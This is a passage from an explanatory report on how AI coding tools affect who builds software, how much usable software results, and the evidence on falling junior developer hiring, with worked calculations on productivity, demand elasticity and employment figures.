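Later changes also depended on the AI. The app displayed its database queries but did not let anyone edit them. At the time of publication, the two testers were still collecting faults and suggestions to send back to AI Studio. The app held only invented pupils' data. Using it for real trips would have meant entering real children's names, birth dates and payments, and somebody at the school would have had to decide whether that was safe.

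*Vibe coding for clinicians* describes two apps for eye clinics. One calculates the number of weeks since a patient's last eye injection. Its maker built it in under 15 minutes and estimates that it saves 30 seconds per patient, so it takes about 30 patients to save as much time as it took to build. The other, Cataract Calendar, makes a personal eye-drop timetable for people recovering from surgery. It won a hospital competition, and patients have commented on it, but its makers still planned quality checks and a hospital review before trying it in normal care.

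The doctors who wrote *Vibe coding for clinicians* propose matching the checks to the use:

- For a personal tool that involves no patient data and does not affect clinical decisions, the maker's own testing is enough. The injection calculator belongs here, although somebody did review its code.
- For a tool that a team shares, such as a rota, a second person should review the logic, and a named person should be responsible for maintaining it.
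- For a tool that patients use, that holds identifiable data or that could directly influence treatment, the hospital should validate and approve it before use. The doctors strongly recommend involving a professional developer.

If a colleague started using the injection calculator to schedule treatment, the same code would need stricter checks, because an error could delay someone else's injection.

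### Three barriers to entry

These results are easier to reconcile if the entry barrier is really three barriers, which AI has lowered by different amounts.

Nearly everyone was once unable to build software because they couldn't write the code, but AI has largely removed that barrier for small apps. A teacher with no training used AI to make a database app with several linked forms in seven minutes, and students who knew little about web programming made a game with it about as well as students who knew a lot. There is less evidence for large programs or for software whose work isn't visible on a screen.

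AI has only partly removed the barrier of knowing whether the code is right. Builders can often judge results in their own field better than a developer could, as the teacher could with class lists and the eye doctor with treatment intervals. They are less able to judge anything that doesn't show up in normal use, such as a security hole or a rule that nobody thought to state. The tests that agents run help catch crashes and obvious bugs, but they can only check the program against what someone has asked for or what the AI has guessed.

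The last barrier is being trusted to run software that other people depend on. Private tools never required that trust, which is why hobby projects and personal calculators have gained the most from AI. For other software, the barrier has hardly changed. A hospital that approves an app takes responsibility for it, and building the app faster does not speed up the review. If cheap apps arrive in large numbers, reviewers could become a bottleneck.

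An experiment could measure all three. Researchers would recruit developers and complete beginners, give them a current AI agent, and describe a problem without listing the requirements. After scoring the apps, they would ask each builder which faults remained and compare the answers with an expert's list. Finally, an independent reviewer would decide which apps were fit to run with real data, without knowing who had built them. If beginners matched developers only on the first score, AI would have made programming easier without making beginners any better at judging software.

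### Juniors who find entry harder

Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil for *Verification-Conditioned Use*, published in July 2026. Nearly all thought it had become harder for beginners to enter the job market. One complained that employers expect interns to already have years of experience.

Only two interviewees explicitly blamed AI. One said companies now demand more because "AI builds the code that juniors used to write". Three others described a generally tight job market, and Bastos and Ribeiro note that hiring of beginners had also shrunk for economic reasons unrelated to AI. The interviews reflect how 13 people, most of them from one region, see the market, and cannot establish how much harder entry has become or why. All 13 had jobs, so the study missed people who had failed to get in, who would probably have been gloomier.

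The juniors' complaint is compatible with the success of the teacher and the doctors. A person can build a useful app without being hired, and employers value the ability to produce code less when every other applicant has it too. Several of the juniors thought the advantage had shifted to people who can tell whether code is right. If they are right, employers are selecting for people who can overcome the second and third barriers, which AI has lowered least.

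The juniors' habits fit this, since most decided whether to use AI for a task by asking whether they could check the result. "I only use AI for things I already know how to do," said one, who worked at a large technology company. But on a financial project, another let AI write a business rule that he did not fully understand. The client noticed the error, and the team had to undo the operations, whereas a hobbyist might have lost only an evening to the same mistake.

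## Telling whether cheaper code means more useful software and more work for developers

AI has made code much cheaper to produce, but users benefit only if the code ends up in software they want. Whether developers benefit depends on how much more software people buy when its price falls. Neither effect can be measured by the amount of code developers write.

### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures output at six stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It combines public activity with Microsoft's confidential records of who used GitHub Copilot, and compares three generations of tools: code completion from 2022, agents that a developer supervises (such as Claude Code), and agents that carry out a whole task alone and then open a pull request.

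Developers often try a new tool when they are about to be busy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count work they would have done anyway as an effect of the tool. The researchers paired each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had been similarly active in the 12 weeks before it. They chose developers from the previous year because many in the adopter's own year were probably using AI without leaving a public trace.

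The table shows how much weekly output changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, compared with each developer's average before adoption. A project is a repository, which holds a program's files and their history. A release is a version packaged for people to use. The last column adds up the three effects.

| Stage | Code completion | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Output with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
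| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | cannot release | 1.3 times |

Counting lines of code would suggest that developers had become 17 times as productive, while counting releases would show a gain of 30 per cent. Part of the gap arises because agents tend to write longer code than people do. But that does not explain why commits rose so much more than releases, or why the gains also shrink with code completion, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

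Busy periods may still account for some of the gains. When the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a packaging tool without AI, its adopters' commits settled about 23 per cent higher. Even if that whole increase were bias, most of the 109 per cent gain for supervised agents would remain.

The effect on releases is less certain. It was 29 per cent for Claude Code, but about 1 per cent for GitHub's supervised agent and zero for OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code may have been the better tool, or its users may already have been more skilled. The calculation also leaves out everyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, because it compares releases with an earlier average. The study excludes app-building services such as Lovable and Replit as well. The 30 per cent therefore describes people who were already releasing software and doesn't cover, for example, a teacher making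 a first app.

The tools have improved since then. These developers adopted agents during 2025, and the gain in commits among the earliest Claude Code users rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out that November. Totals for all public GitHub projects are consistent with these individual results. Merged pull requests and new projects have both been above their earlier trends since early 2025, and merged pull requests have accelerated more.

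### The weak link

Suppose an agent writes 20 changes a day and a senior developer can review five. If the agent's output doubles to 40, the team still gets five reviewed changes. Economists call this the weak-link hypothesis, which holds that the slowest stage of production limits the output.

Real teams are a little more flexible, because clearer code or better tests would let the senior review faster. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero when the two must be used in fixed proportions, like changes and reviews in the example, and above 1 when plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25 between the output of each stage, which AI can multiply, and the human effort needed at the next.

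In their model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor of A while human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight θ is the importance of the earlier stage's output relative to human effort. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3.

With equal weights, if AI doubles the code, A^ρ is 2^−3, or one eighth. The average of one eighth and 1 is 0.5625, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, so output grows by 21 per cent. If AI supplies unlimited code, A^ρ falls to zero, the average becomes 0.5, and the result is 1.26, so more code can't raise output by more than 26 per cent.

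Equal weights are only an illustration. The weight that best fits the data is 0.75, which gives a gain of 43 per cent for a doubling and a maximum gain of 59 per cent. These gains are for a single stage, and five stages separate lines of code from releases. Code completion more than tripled the lines of code, and applying the formula five times to that increase predicts 9.1 per cent more releases, compared with the 10.2 per cent observed. In this model, even unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.5 per cent, so code completion had already produced nearly all the extra releases possible from a tool that only writes code.

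Agents do more than write code, which is why supervised agents raised commits and pull requests much more than the model would predict from lines alone. Developers can also use the time they save on typing to do more reviews, but the model holds their effort at every later stage fixed. The researchers call the model highly stylised, and they chose two of its numbers to match five results for one tool from 2022. The 0.25 is good evidence that human work held back that tool, but it does not set a permanent limit on agents. The limit would disappear if agents could review and release code reliably.

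### More apps, but hardly more use

The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, gives estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower of the number of new apps in Apple's App Store. About 600,000 arrived in 2025, 30 per cent more than in 2024. About 560,000 arrived in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in the first half of 2025. The record for a full year is about 890,000, in 2016. The Information reports Sensor Tower's figure for the first quarter of 2026 as 235,800, which leaves about 324,000 for the second quarter, so the number of new apps was still rising fast.

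MacStories' *App Store Chaos* (2026) warns that Sensor Tower has no access to Apple's sales data and extrapolates from data it collects itself. Appfigures, a rival firm, found similar growth, and estimated that iOS app launches in April were 89 per cent higher than a year earlier (Digital Today, 2026).

Sensor Tower estimates that app downloads grew by only 3 per cent in 2025, to 35.4 billion, and by 2 per cent in the first half of 2026, to 17.6 billion. But these totals include every popular old app, so hundreds of thousands of modestly successful new apps would hardly change them. The 2 per cent rise is about 345 million downloads, which would average some 600 for each of the 560,000 new apps if they accounted for all of it.

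Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app, spent about seven weeks building a news reader with AI and getting it ready for the app store. The Star reports that it had 1,300 downloads and made about $500 in profit, or roughly $70 for each week of work. His second app, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week to make. It had 20,000 downloads and made $3,000.

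A sharper test counts only the use of new apps. Demirer and colleagues added up the use of each month's new apps over the following three months. They estimated use from the number of ratings on iOS and from downloads elsewhere. New iOS apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and new apps on Google's Play Store recovered from 42,000 a month to 60,000. But the combined use of each month's new releases was flat or falling in all three stores. New programs did not surge on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

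A larger share of the new apps also attracted almost no users. The share of iOS apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 per cent.

The researchers conclude that people are not finding apps that suit them better either, since such apps should attract at least a small audience. The percentages do not quite prove this. If 21 per cent of 40,000 apps attract ten raters, that is 8,400 apps. If the number of apps doubles and only 14 per cent attract ten raters, that is 11,200, so users have more apps with an audience to choose from. Still, total use did not rise, so any benefit would have to come from people switching to apps they liked better.

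Either the extra apps are worse or people are not discovering them. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) reports that the quality of the apps developers pitch to the site has not dropped much, despite the increase in number. By July, MacStories was noticing that many new developers wrote in only after launching their apps, which had hardly any reviews. This suggests that discovery is at least part of the problem, although MacStories hears only from developers who write to it.

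Apple's reviews may also slow the release of apps. The Star mentions a developer who complained in March of waiting about a month. Apple said that the app had needed additional technical review and that the company handles 90 per cent of submissions within 48 hours.

### Software outside the stores

App stores don't include private tools such as the school-trip app and the eye-injection calculator, and Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out software used inside companies. A private tool can be useful without a large audience. If an eye doctor sees 40 injection patients a week and the calculator saves 30 seconds on each, it saves 20 minutes a week, or about 17 hours in a 50-week year.

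This is a fair objection to judging all new software by app downloads, but it doesn't show that the private tools are useful. Download data misses a dashboard that its maker stopped opening after a week, just as it misses the calculator. Private software does start with a known user and a known problem, so discovery is less of an obstacle.

An employer could check whether the tools its staff build are useful by listing those built in one quarter and seeing which are still in use six months later. Suppose staff spent five hours on each of 200 tools, for a total of 1,000 hours. If 30 are still in use and each saves two hours a week, together they save 60 hours a week and recover the building time in about 17 weeks. Assuming that all 200 save two hours a week would cut the estimate to two and a half weeks. Neither estimate includes the time needed to fix the tools when they break.

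### How demand decides the number of jobs

More software does not necessarily mean more work for developers, because each piece takes less labour. Suppose AI makes developers A times as productive and the price of software falls to 1/A of its old level. The elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Customers will then buy A^e times as much software. Each unit takes 1/A as much labour as before, so total labour changes by a factor of A^e × 1/A, or A^(e−1).

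If productivity doubles in an industry of 100 developers and *e* is 0.5, customers buy 41 per cent more software, which takes only 71 developers to produce. If *e* is 1, they buy twice as much and the industry still needs 100 developers. If *e* is 1.5, they buy 2.83 times as much and the industry needs 141. Jobs grow when *e* is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1, and a bigger productivity gain makes the change larger in either direction.

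Choosing the right gain therefore matters. The table applies the formula to three of the gains that Demirer and colleagues measured and to a simple doubling.

| Gain in productivity | Jobs if *e* = 0.5 | Jobs if *e* = 1 | Jobs if *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (releases) | −12% | 0% | +14% |
| 2 times | −29% | 0% | +41% |
| 2.8 times (commits) | −40% | 0% | +67% |
| 17.3 times (lines of code) | −76% | 0% | +316% |

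Customers pay for working software, so the first row is closest to the right measure. The last row measures something nobody pays for, and anyone using it would predict that the occupation will either collapse or quadruple. Even releases are an imperfect measure, because one may be a new product and another a small correction.

Three assumptions in the formula matter a great deal:

- Prices fall in step with productivity. If developers become twice as productive but their employers cut prices by only a quarter, an *e* of 1.5 gives 54 per cent more sales and 23 per cent fewer jobs.
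- Developers make all the extra software. With a doubling and an *e* of 1.5, people use 2.83 times as much software. If marketing managers and other builders make 30 per cent of it themselves, developers make only 1.98 times as much as before, and the 41 per cent gain in jobs turns into a loss of 1 per cent.
- Nothing else changes. If companies want more software for other reasons, such as new regulations, developers may gain jobs even when *e* is below 1.

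The elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how customers respond to the price of software. It is different from the 0.25 in the weak-link calculation, which measures how well code can replace human effort in making software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* does not estimate *e*, and its app data would be a poor basis for an estimate because most apps were free to download even before AI.

To estimate *e*, a researcher would need to know how much the price of software fell and how much that fall increased purchases. Suppose the price of custom business software drops by 20 per cent and companies order 30 per cent more of it. If the lower price caused the whole increase, *e* is about 1.18. A price cut of 20 per cent corresponds to a productivity gain of 25 per cent, so the number of jobs is multiplied by 1.30/1.25, a rise of 4 per cent. But if orders would have grown by 10 per cent at the old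 price, the lower price accounts for only a further increase of 18 per cent. Then *e* is about 0.75, and AI reduces the number of jobs by more than 5 per cent instead of raising it.

*e* probably differs between kinds of software. A company with a payroll system will not buy a second one when the price halves, though it may order improvements. A large fall in price could bring in many new orders for small tools for a single office, since many of them were never worth a developer's salary. But these are also the tools that office workers can now most easily make themselves, so developers may not get the work. Demand should respond more over several years than over a few months, because companies need time to think of new uses.

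### Which tasks AI takes over

The formula treats all developers' work as alike, so it cannot show who gets the jobs. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of automation on an occupation depends on whether it removes the easier tasks or the harder ones. If the easier tasks go, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do can earn more. If the harder tasks go, more people can do the job, and the competition tends to hold down wages. Slides for an economics course at MIT (2026) apply this to an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks:

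| Tasks automated | Expertise needed | Employment | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier ones | Rises | Flat or falls | Rise |
| Harder ones | Falls | Rises | Flat or fall |

Productivity rises in both cases, so measuring productivity alone is not enough to tell them apart. *Expertise* finds both patterns in past automation. For example, the number of accounting clerks fell but their pay rose after computers took over routine parts of their work.

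Writing code is the easy part of some jobs and the hard part of others. For a senior developer at a bank, typing a routine fix is easy, but deciding whether it is safe is hard. If an agent does the typing, the remaining job needs more expertise and is harder for a beginner to enter. For someone who makes simple websites for local shops, writing the code was the hard part, and it kept shopkeepers from making the sites themselves. Once AI writes the code, many more people can offer the service, and its price is likely to fall. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect that the same technology can raise the barriers to elite occupations and open up other work. AI could therefore multiply the number of people who build software while reducing the number of beginners employers want. However, the evidence in *Expertise* comes from older kinds of automation, so it cannot confirm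 that this is happening with AI.

The effect also depends on whether AI helps a person with a task or does the task alone. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) model an economy in which some people do routine work and others solve the problems that the routine workers cannot. They compare AI that can only give advice with AI that can also work independently. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, summarises their finding that AI that only advises mainly benefits the least knowledgeable people, while autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable.

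Advice from an AI helps junior developers more than senior ones, because juniors would often get stuck without it and seniors mostly know the answer. But an AI that can carry out routine tasks alone competes with juniors for those tasks, while seniors gain a cheap assistant and still handle the difficult cases. Code completion is closer to giving advice and agents are closer to working alone, so advances in AI could have helped juniors at first and harmed them later.

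The larger gains for less experienced developers in the early trial at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company fit the first half of this prediction. The data on agents are harder to interpret. Demirer and colleagues found that supervised agents raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active. This may not mean that agents favour beginners, because the least active group started from 0.4 commits a week and gained about 0.9, while the most active started from 20.7 and gained about 13. Low activity also need not mean little experience, as in the earlier Copilot report. And a junior who produces more commits may still be worse off if an employer can get the same commits from an agent.

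Total employment can conceal such changes. Suppose a company has 70 senior developers and 30 juniors. Cheaper code brings in enough new projects to raise the total to 110, but agents do much of the routine work and the juniors' share falls from 30 to 20 per cent. The company now employs 88 seniors and 22 juniors.

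## Measuring the fall in junior hiring

To judge what has happened to juniors, researchers need data that separates them from other workers. The US government's monthly household survey records age and occupation, but it reaches too few young people in any one occupation to give a steady figure. Researchers therefore use other sources, and the definition of a junior varies between them.

| Source | Who counts as a junior | What it measures | What it misses |
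|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | Workers in their early twenties | How many people firms employ each month | Older career changers, and firms outside the sample |
| Job postings | Anyone who fits an advert that asks for little experience | What employers say they want | Jobs that nobody advertised, and adverts that led to no hire |
| CVs and online profiles | People with a junior title or few years of work | Moves into, between and out of jobs | People who have no profile or rarely update it |
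| Graduate unemployment | People with a recent degree in the subject | How many want a job and have none | Graduates who settled for other work, and self-taught developers |

Payroll records are the best of these sources for showing whether fewer young people hold developer jobs. Job postings change sooner, because an employer can rewrite an advert in an afternoon.

### Payroll records of young workers

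*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for many American employers. The August 2026 edition covers the period up to June 2026. Its main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The sample is a balanced panel, meaning it contains the same firms in every month from January 2021, so the numbers do not change merely because ADP has won or lost a customer.

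The researchers sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is used for. Exposure does not measure what any employer has adopted. Software developers are in the most exposed fifth, along with accountants and receptionists, while cleaners and plumbers are in the least exposed. Each fifth has the same number of occupations, but in November 2022 the most exposed had 38.3 per cent of the sample's workers and the least exposed had 6.4 per cent, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the main results every month.

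The study reports six facts about the period since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out:

1. There is no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind. Employment of 22 to 25 year olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three, which leaves it 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.
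3. The gap has widened, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026.
4. The cause is less hiring rather than more departures. Young workers became less likely to leave their employers, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.
5. The declines are mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI instead of working through them with it. The researchers take this distinction from Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models. Employment growth for 22 to 25 year olds was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of extra automation.
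6. Base pay has hardly diverged between more and less exposed occupations. It excludes bonuses, overtime and company shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income.

The fourth fact is that young people who already had jobs have mostly kept them, while fewer new ones have been hired. This fact matters most for the skills pipeline, the route by which students become juniors and juniors become seniors.

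Among software developers, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports large declines at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the fall among young developers at 20 per cent. After ChatGPT's release, pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, but the gap later narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this may be because firms mainly cut hiring of lower-paid engineers. That would increase average pay without anyone getting a raise.

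### What the 19 per cent means

It is easy to mistake the 19 per cent for a fall in employment, or for a figure about developers. It is neither.

By the study's figures, about 570 of every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, and 430 were in the rest. By June 2026, employment in the exposed group had fallen by 11 per cent to 507, while employment in the rest had grown by 10 per cent to 473. If the exposed jobs had also grown by 10 per cent, there would have been 627 of them. The actual number is 120 lower, a shortfall of 19 per cent (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). About half of the shortfall is jobs that disappeared, and the other half is growth that did not happen.

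Total employment in the age group fell from 1,000 to 980, because the 43 jobs added in less exposed occupations offset about two thirds of the 63 lost in exposed ones. The gap also depends on movement between the two groups. Suppose 30 of the 473 people in less exposed jobs would have taken exposed ones if employers there had been hiring. The two groups would then number 537 in exposed jobs and 443 in less exposed ones, and the gap would be under 9 per cent, with the same number of young people in work. Someone who becomes a stock clerk instead of a developer widens the gap by both lowering the exposed total and raising the less exposed one. The 19 per cent gap therefore measures how far young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen relative to less exposed ones, and it overstates how many young people are out of work.

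The headline figures in earlier editions were relative declines of 13 per cent, with data to July 2025, and 16 per cent, with data to September 2025. They came from a statistical model that compared groups of workers within the same firm, to remove the effect of firms growing or shrinking overall. The 19 per cent is a plain comparison of growth rates, so it is not directly comparable with those figures. On the current measure, the gap has grown by four points, from 15 to 19 per cent, rather than the six points suggested by comparing 13 with 19.

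Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now prefer the plain comparison because it requires no modelling choices. The older method had also become less reliable after they improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and began filling in missing titles. With those changes, and under the original rules for choosing firms, the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth shrank from about 11 per cent to about 5 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth held up, at about 12 per cent.

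ADP has no job title for roughly 30 per cent of workers, and the researchers fill the gaps from the same person's other records where they can. With this step, employment of 22 to 25 year olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations is 12 per cent below its November 2022 level. Without it, the fall is 8 per cent, so a third of the measured fall depends on how the researchers handle missing job titles.

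Compared with the American economy, the sample also has too many large firms and very few with fewer than ten employees. The main panel excludes firms founded after January 2021, so it misses beginners who join new start-ups. The researchers compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, for 2022 to 2024. Among young workers, growth in the most exposed fifth was 13 percentage points lower than in the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but only 2 points lower in the survey, too small a difference to distinguish from zero.

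The disagreement comes mostly from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey, so the payroll figures are more trustworthy for young developers than for young Americans in general. They do not show what caused the gap, and the researchers' summary of the new edition, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, leaves open how much of it is due to AI.

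### How totals hide the fall

Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of the ADP sample in November 2022. If their share among developers is about 8 per cent, a group of 1,000 developers includes 80 of them. A fall of 20 per cent leaves 64 and reduces the total by 1.6 per cent, to 984. If the other 920 developers meanwhile increase by 5 per cent to 966, the total reaches 1,030. An official who looked only at the total would see growth of 3 per cent and miss the 20 per cent fall among the youngest developers.

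Even the number of young developers responds slowly to a change in hiring. Suppose the 80 are spread evenly over ages 22 to 25, so that 20 turn 26 each year and employers replace them with 20 new 22-year-olds. Employers then cut their intake by a quarter, to 15 a year, and keep it there.

| Years after the cut | Hired each year | Developers aged 22 to 25 | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
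| 0 | 20 | 80 | 0% |
| 1 | 15 | 75 | −6% |
| 2 | 15 | 70 | −12.5% |
| 3 | 15 | 65 | −19% |
| 4 | 15 | 60 | −25% |

Hiring dropped once and then stayed level, yet the number of young developers kept falling for four years. Part of the widening between July 2025 and June 2026 could have happened the same way, so it does not prove that employers cut hiring again that year. A researcher could find out by looking at the number of hires in each year.

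### Postings by years of experience

A study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and the non-profit Girls Who Code sorts adverts for developers by the experience they ask for. Girls Who Code describes *Computer Science Still Matters* as drawing on tens of millions of job postings, the career histories of women with computer science degrees, and focus groups. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job*, gives its main figures:

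| | Early 2022 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Postings that ask for two years' experience or less | 19.3% | 14.1% |
| Postings that ask for ten years or more | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| All other postings | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Median advertised pay, entry level | about $95,000 | $114,000 |
| Median advertised pay, senior | $137,000 | $173,000 |

The share of adverts for beginners fell by 5.2 percentage points and the share for veterans rose by the same amount, while the share for those in between did not change. Adverts for veterans had already overtaken those for beginners by early 2023.

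The share of postings for beginners fell by 27 per cent, from 19.3 per cent in early 2022 to 14.1 per cent. The summary attached to Lichtenberg's article misreports this as a 27 per cent fall in the number of such postings. If total postings dropped from 1,000 to 700, for example, postings for beginners would fall from 193 to 99, or by about half. The starting date makes a large difference because developer postings on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022, as Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) note in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*. The Burning Glass study does measure the number of entry-level developer postings, which has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since ChatGPT's launch, when the peak had already passed.

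One job advert in seven still asks for two years of experience or less, so Lichtenberg's claim that employers have "just stopped hiring people to learn on the job" is too strong. Some of those adverts, though, ask for exactly two years, which a new graduate doesn't have.

Pay rose 26 per cent for senior jobs and 20 per cent for entry-level ones, partly because of inflation. Entry-level pay reached about $118,000 in late 2025 and then slipped. A typical senior advert offered 44 per cent more than an entry-level one in early 2022 and 52 per cent more in early 2026. Autor and Thompson would expect roughly this pattern of fewer openings for beginners and better pay for experts if AI were taking over the easier tasks.

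Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, used a different definition, counting a posting as junior if it asked for three years of experience or less. Their data was a nearly complete collection of American online job postings from the data company Lightcast. In the 12 months after November 2022, junior developer postings fell by about 15 per cent relative to senior ones. This is a relative decline because all developer postings were falling. For example, if senior postings drop by 40 per cent and junior postings by 49 per cent, the relative decline is 15 per cent.

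They also tested whether employers had switched to more senior job titles or raised the requirements for existing ones. Most of the increase came from employers asking for more experience under the same title. A "software engineer I" job that used to require one year of experience might now require three, a change that would not show up in a count of job titles. The remaining junior adverts put more weight on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but not on specialist AI skills.

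The relative decline was mostly among larger firms and in larger labour markets. ADP's sample also leans towards large firms, so if small firms have kept hiring beginners, both studies would overstate the national fall in junior hiring.

Employers may also accept less experience than their adverts ask for, such as one year instead of three. Westby and colleagues cite earlier research in which employers raised their requirements when jobs were scarce and lowered them again when workers were scarce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention that AI makes adverts so easy to write that employers post more of them with less intention of hiring anyone.

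### The recovery since 2025

American job postings for software developers grew by nearly 15 per cent between February 2025 and July 2026, while postings of all kinds fell by 7 per cent, according to 中财网's *AI工具后软件开发岗位反弹 招聘增近15%* (2026) ("Software development jobs rebound after AI tools, with postings up nearly 15 per cent"), a Chinese report on research by Indeed. Developer postings were still about 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level. If that level is 100, they rose from about 63 to 72.5, recovering roughly a quarter of the shortfall.

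Most of the new postings were for senior roles, and Tech Times UK also describes a recovery led by senior and AI-related jobs. Beginners may therefore have gained little from the recovery.

The recovery may also have paused. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports in November that demand for engineers has stalled, based on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies and a database that tracks the job changes of 124 million professionals. Indeed also carries adverts from banks, hospitals and shops, so developer hiring could still be rising outside the technology industry while it is flat within it.

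The fall in junior hiring is well documented only for the United States, and evidence from other countries is less consistent. Developers' share of all postings rose in Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia over the same period, according to 中财网. In India, the country with the most new GitHub accounts, IANS's *India's job postings rebound in July, ending three-month slide* (2026) reports that postings on Indeed were 8.3 per cent higher in July 2026 than a year earlier and 84 per cent above their level before the pandemic. Postings for IT infrastructure, operations and support fell by 24 per cent, but these jobs involve running servers and answering help desks, not developing software. None of these figures separates beginners from experienced staff.

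### Graduates without work

About 7.1 per cent of recent American graduates in computer science and computer engineering are unemployed, according to an Associated Press analysis that Hollingsworth and Forster cite. Graduates in philosophy, art history and ethnic studies have higher employment rates. During the coding boom, some computer science students received job offers without applying.

The graduate unemployment rate is the only one of the four measures that counts people who looked for work and found none, but it depends on the number of graduates as much as on the number of jobs. If employers have 93 jobs for 96 graduates, about 3 per cent are unemployed. If the number of graduates then rises to 100 and the number of jobs stays the same, the rate rises to 7 per cent. Hollingsworth and Forster attribute part of the 7.1 per cent rate to the large number of students who enrolled during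 the boom.

The unemployment rate also counts graduates as employed whatever job they take. Jack Zemke, a computer science student at Tulane University, sent out hundreds of applications, and most got no reply. Days before he graduated, an employee of a civil engineering firm approached him at a conference, looking for someone to promote AI within the company. He worked there for a year before an AI start-up hired him. He counts the same in the unemployment figures as a classmate who went straight to Google. If the firm never advertised the position, his job is also missing from the postings data, and payroll records would count him as a developer only if his job title matched.

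Enrolment in computer science is declining, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026), so graduate unemployment could fall in a few years even if employers don't add any junior jobs.

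## Telling whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, US interest rates had been rising since March, technology companies were ending a hiring spree, many office workers had settled into working from home, and a tax change had made software more expensive to develop. Any of these could have reduced junior hiring, so its fall after ChatGPT's release is weak evidence that AI was the cause. To separate these causes, researchers look for workers or firms that one cause should affect and another should not.

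### What each cause predicts

Higher interest rates make firms postpone projects that take years to pay off. Over-hiring in 2021 and 2022 would have left technology companies with more staff than they needed, and they could shrink by not hiring. The tax change, to Section 174 of the US tax code, meant that from 2022 firms could not deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they spent the money. A company that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers could owe tax despite having nothing left.

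Remote work could hurt juniors because seniors find it harder to supervise and teach them from a distance. Offshoring moves work to countries where developers earn less. A glut of graduates means more applicants for each job, even if employers offer as many jobs as before.

| Cause | Ages | Occupations | Firms | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Juniors, if it does beginners' tasks | Those with tasks AI can do | Those that adopt AI | After November 2022, growing as AI improves |
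| Interest rates | All | Those that depend on borrowing, such as construction | Those that need to borrow | From March 2022, easing when rates fall |
| Over-hiring | All | Developers and other technology jobs | Those that grew fastest in the boom | From 2022 until staffing is back to normal |
| US tax change | All | Developers and researchers | American firms that develop software | From 2022 |
| Remote work | Juniors | Those that people can do from home | Those that kept remote work | From about 2020, and lasting |
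| Offshoring | Any | Those that people can do from abroad | Those with foreign staff or contractors | Gradual |
| Glut of graduates | New graduates | Those that recruit from popular degrees | Any | As large classes graduate |

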